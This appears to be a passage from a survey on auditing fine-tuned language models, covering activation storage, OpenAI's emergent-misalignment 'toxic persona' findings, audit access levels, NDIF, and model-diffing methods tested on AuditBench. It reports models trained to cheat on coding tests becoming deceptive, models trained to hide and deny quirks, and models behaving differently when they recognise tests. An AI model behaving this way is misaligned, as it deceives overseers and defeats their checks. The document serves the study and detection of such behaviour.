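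A comparison involves two models, but they don't have to be in memory together. A researcher can run the base model, save its activations, and then load the fine-tuned one. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, saving every activation for 500,000 tokens takes

32 × 4,096 × 500,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 GB

or 262 GB for both models. Most of the methods in earlier sections need much less.

| What the researcher saves from each model | Size |
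|---|---|
| Every layer, 500,000 tokens | 131 GB |
| One layer, 500,000 tokens | 4.1 GB |
| One layer, one activation for each of 450 prompts | 3.7 MB |
| Five average activations, as in the Activation Difference Lens | 41 KB |

A student with one graphics card can therefore train a probe. Training a crosscoder is more demanding. At this width, storing one layer of activations from both models for 200 million tokens would take 3.3 TB, so it can be easier to compute them as needed during training.

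### Recovering attention patterns

Attention patterns are harder to save because fast attention code such as FlashAttention never stores them. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so the code can calculate it as one sum divided by another. It goes through the tokens in small blocks and keeps a running total for each sum. It rescales the totals to stop the exponentials from becoming too large, and discards each block's scores after adding them. This gives the exact output without storing a full row of attention weights. It is faster mainly because it avoids moving a very large table in and out of the processor's main memory.

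To see the patterns, researchers usually switch to slower code that does build the table. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 patterns for every text. For a 1,000-token text they take

1,024 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 2 GB

and for a 10,000-token text, about 205 GB. Nearly half the entries are zeros, because a token can't attend to later ones, but the cost still grows with the square of the length.

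If only a few heads matter, a researcher can save storage by keeping their queries and keys and recomputing the patterns later. At 10,000 tokens, one head's queries and keys take about 5 MB (with 128 coordinates per vector), compared with 200 MB for its pattern. A researcher who only wants a divergence for each head can also run the two models together, compare their patterns one layer at a time and save only the divergences.

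### GPT-4o

OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning by outside developers in August 2024, at $25 per million training tokens (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). Betley and colleagues used this service for their emergent misalignment experiment with insecure code, so they could question the fine-tuned model but not look inside it. Only OpenAI could run both versions of GPT-4o and record their hidden layers to find out what had changed in the activations.

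Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did so in 2025 and found the "toxic persona" feature described earlier. Some of their other results show what outsiders had been missing. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, the feature became noticeably more active once 5 per cent of the data was incorrect, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared only when incorrect examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code.

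They also trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. The resulting model scored zero for misalignment on the main test, but the feature was more active in it than in a version trained without cheating. Other tests showed that the cheating model had become more deceptive, so the feature's higher activity reflected a real problem that the main test missed.

This is promising as an early warning, but the researchers already knew which feature to watch because they had found it in plainly misaligned models. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the 100 that increased most. An auditor would have to recognise these four among the 100, and the researchers did not test whether someone could do this without knowing the behaviour in advance.

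OpenAI published the method, details of the datasets, a code repository, and descriptions of the ten most influential features with examples of the text that activates them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggested that other researchers might use open-weight models that Turner and colleagues had trained to show the same effect. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can apply the method to other models but can't check the original measurements.

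OpenAI's researchers have continued the work themselves. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that strengthening them makes the models behave better. Weakening them in the original model often did little, which suggests that they protect against misalignment but that losing them isn't enough to cause it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used features to investigate individual bad answers.

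Outsiders will soon be unable to run the behavioural half of the experiment as well. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and even existing customers won't be able to start new training after 6 January 2027. GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions are due to shut down on 14 January. Microsoft plans to keep its customers' fine-tuned copies running until 31 March 2027. After that, outsiders probably won't be able to repeat Betley and colleagues' experiment on the original model.

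### Do auditors need to see inside?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testing outputs can reveal failures, but no finite number of tests can rule out others, and the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, examine representations, and fine-tune the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that its safety training only hides. They add that having the weights from before and after a fix helps auditors judge whether it worked.

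One of their examples is too optimistic about probes. In it, an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. They say that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such pandering than any set of sample answers. But a capable model will almost certainly represent something the user has just said, so the probe will nearly always succeed, whether or not the model panders. If it failed, the auditor might just have used the wrong type of probe. Ablating the direction that represents the user's politics and checking whether the answers changed would be more informative.

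*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box audits should be the minimum, because they work on any kind of model and measure how the system behaves. They also carry less risk than deeper access. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who want white-box access in addition to ordinary testing.

The case for deeper access has become stronger as models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models may behave differently when they can tell a test from real use. Good answers in a test are then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Looking at the activations is one way to check whether the model recognised the test.

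Developers keep weights private partly because the weights are their most valuable trade secret and can't be recalled once public. Casper and colleagues also cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of a model's safety training. Publishing weights so that researchers can study safety training therefore also lets other people remove it. This is a good argument against publishing the most dangerous models' weights, but a weaker one against letting a few trusted auditors measure activations under supervision.

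### Access without the weights

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers experiment on models without hosting them. Northeastern University runs it with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. A researcher writes ordinary code saying which activations to read or change, and the accompanying software, NNsight, turns that code into a list of operations and sends it to the server. The server carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Several people can share one loaded copy of a model.

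To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, a researcher could run the same texts through both checkpoints, average the activations on the server, and download a few kilobytes instead of many gigabytes. By 2026 the service was open free of charge to researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B among the service's models and says users can load others on demand, including checkpoints.

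NDIF removes the cost of hardware, but it hosts only models whose weights are already public. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents the same software as a way to study a large model without having a copy of its weights. Outsiders would need this to study closed models. The developer would still have to control what leaves the server. Casper and colleagues point out that some intermediate values, such as the products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights.

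They describe two other arrangements. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and submit the code for the developer to run on the real one. An open-weight model would be a good mock model, and most of the code for probes and crosscoders would need little change to run on the real one. Alternatively, auditors could work on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. This gives them more freedom but costs more and limits how many people can take part.

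According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give qualified external evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients and token scores. The code also mentions access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, which could serve as a partial "before" model. But developers can skip the external evaluation if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

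As of early 2026, access to model internals was still "highly limited" and depended on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common definitions of access levels, so that "grey-box" access means the same thing to all of them.

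### How much do the weights add?

Access to weights may help less than expected if the aim is only to discover what a fine-tune does. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) compares a method that needs both models' weights with one that needs only their scores for the next token. The comparison uses AuditBench, a set of 56 models built by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and was further trained to deny it.

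The weight-based method starts from the difference ΔW between the fine-tuned and base versions of each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes this as a sum of simple matrices, from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The researchers kept only the first term and added it back to the base model. They hoped that this term would contain the hidden behaviour and that the smaller terms would contain the training to deny it. They then gave the edited model 15 prompts, such as a request to admit to a quirk. An agent based on GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the behaviour.

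*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that at least one guess was right 85 to 98 per cent of the time for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18 to 38 per cent for those that had learned it from example conversations. Ordinary prompting succeeded about 40 per cent of the time on the second group, so the edit didn't help there. One likely reason is that models trained on descriptions can more easily describe themselves. Before they were trained to deny the behaviour, they confessed to it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for the others.

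The output-based method exaggerates the difference between the two models' token scores while the fine-tuned model writes. A simple version of the idea is

new score = tuned score + α(tuned score − reference score)

Suppose α is 2. A common word that scores 5 in both models stays at 5, while a revealing word that scores 3 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the reference rises to 7 and becomes more likely than the common word. If α is too large, the text stops making sense. *Diff Mining* notes this problem in an earlier method of this kind.

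The ICML paper reports that this method matched the weight-based one. It also worked without the base model, using a reference model prompted to behave safely. The paper calls the method black-box, but it needs token scores, which many commercial services don't provide in full. Casper and colleagues would count access to those scores as grey-box.

This is good evidence that token scores can be enough to find a hidden behaviour, at least in models that have only one and learned it through LoRA. The weight-based method did much worse on a model trained to exploit 52 biases, revealing none of them when it kept one term and only three when it kept three. *AuditBench* doesn't show how the output-based method would do on such a model.

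Neither method reads activations, so the comparison reveals little about whether fine-tuning reused a representation or built a new one. The output-only baseline that Kempf and colleagues found competitive with sparse autoencoders has the same limitation. It tended to describe broader differences in behaviour, which may be what an auditor wants.

### Do results on small models carry over?

Most published work studies smaller models because the largest are expensive or secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied only models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing gives 25 per cent. The survey is from 2024, and several studies in earlier sections used models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, but those are still much smaller than the largest open-weight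 models.

Emergent misalignment offers a rare chance to compare open models with GPT-4o, because OpenAI has described what happens inside GPT-4o when it becomes misaligned. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* looked for the same changes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found features for villains and gaslighting that became stronger with misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found a similar pattern in four open models, where features for refusal, empathy and crisis response also became weaker. This weakening fits OpenAI's report that some features protect against misalignment.

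The agreement is encouraging, though most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most in those four models had no obvious link to misalignment. The researchers sorted the features by hand, knowing what OpenAI had found in GPT-4o. The match would be more convincing if people labeled the features without knowing which had risen and which had fallen.

Other details have not carried over. For example, Nadaf could not reproduce in Qwen the benefit of presenting insecure code as teaching material. So small models seem reasonably useful for predicting which kinds of feature are involved, but less useful for predicting when the behaviour will appear. No one has published equivalents in a leading closed model of the more detailed findings from small models, such as the three attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in Qwen2.5-3B. Only the developers of closed models could look for them.
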